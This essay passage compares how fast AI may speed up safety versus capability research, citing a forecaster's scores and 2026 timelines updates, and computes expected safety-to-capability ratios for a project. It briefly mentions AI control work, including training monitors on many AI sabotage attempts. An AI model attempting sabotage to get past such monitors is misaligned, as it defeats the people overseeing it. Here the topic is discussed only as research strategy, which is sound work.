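The balance between helpful and dangerous abilities may favour capabilities by default. One forecaster rated five areas of safety research and five of capability research on how easily AI could speed each of them up tenfold. Each score, from 1 to 10, took seven factors into account and averaged the forecaster's own ratings with those of three AI models. Capability research scored 6.45 on average and safety research 5.21.

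Tools that turn models into agents scored highest, at 7.35, followed by more efficient training and use of models, at 7.09. Alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04. Improvements to pretraining methods scored 5.37, below interpretability, AI control and tests for dangerous capabilities, because they need so much computing power. The forecaster spent about a week on the estimate and predicted the order but not the dates.

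The two most heavily weighted factors almost cancel out. Capability research does much better on feedback, since researchers can usually tell whether a change worked, but safety research does much better on computing power because it depends more on labour, which AI can supply. Doubling the weight on computing power would shrink the gap between the averages from 1.24 to about 0.14. The direction of the forecast seems plausible, but the size of the gap depends heavily on a weight that the forecaster had to guess.

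Commenters raised another reason for doubt. When AI systems can do week-long tasks, developers will need week-long tests to tell whether a new system is better, which will slow capability research, but many safety questions should still be answerable with short tasks. Safety researchers can also use large amounts of mediocre output, such as thousands of clumsy sabotage attempts for training a monitor, whereas a thousand mediocre pretraining ideas are nearly useless.

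If capability research speeds up first, the world's ratio of safety to capability research will fall just before very powerful AI arrives. Work that makes safety research easier to automate would then have a high long-term ratio, even if it makes no model safer this year. The forecaster's suggestions include clearer measures of success, detailed research proposals that AI systems can carry out, and a rule that companies use each new model for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a shorter version of that rule.

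### When the horizon may be a year away

A long-term score depends on when very powerful AI arrives, and a prominent group of forecasters now expects it much sooner than before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project on 10 November, concludes from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI is already making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive of the group's model-based forecasts gave this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

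All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

If they are right, very powerful AI may arrive in one or two years, and a five-year score would mostly cover effects after that point. Suppose it arrives two years, instead of ten, after the chatbot project at the start of this section. If the effects of years two to five are spread evenly, the project has by then added 6.75 units of safety and 4.5 of capability. Its ratio is 1.5 instead of 2.5, and the 31 units of safety from years six to ten come too late. Human researchers working alone would have no hope of solving Soares's 25-year problems in time.

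But calendar years become a poor measure if AI does most of the research. If research moved ten times faster, six months could bring five years' worth of progress, and some of the late safety gains might arrive in time. The capability effects would speed up too, perhaps before the safety gains do. A deliberate slowdown would also restore some of the value of slow research. Lifland and colleagues call for one, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

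Their forecasts also change too often for a reviewer to rely on a single date. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for a related milestone, AI that can replace a company's software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter forecasts, and the large revision came three months later.

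A better method is to average each effect over the possible arrival dates. Suppose there is a 70% chance that very powerful AI arrives after two years and a 30% chance that it arrives after ten. The chatbot project's expected effects are

$$0.7 \times 6.75 + 0.3 \times 40 \approx 16.7 \qquad\qquad 0.7 \times 4.5 + 0.3 \times 16 \approx 8.0$$

for safety and capability, a ratio of about 2.1. Although the ten-year case is less likely, it supplies 12 of the 16.7 units of safety. A funder who planned only for the most likely date would leave out most of the project's expected benefit.
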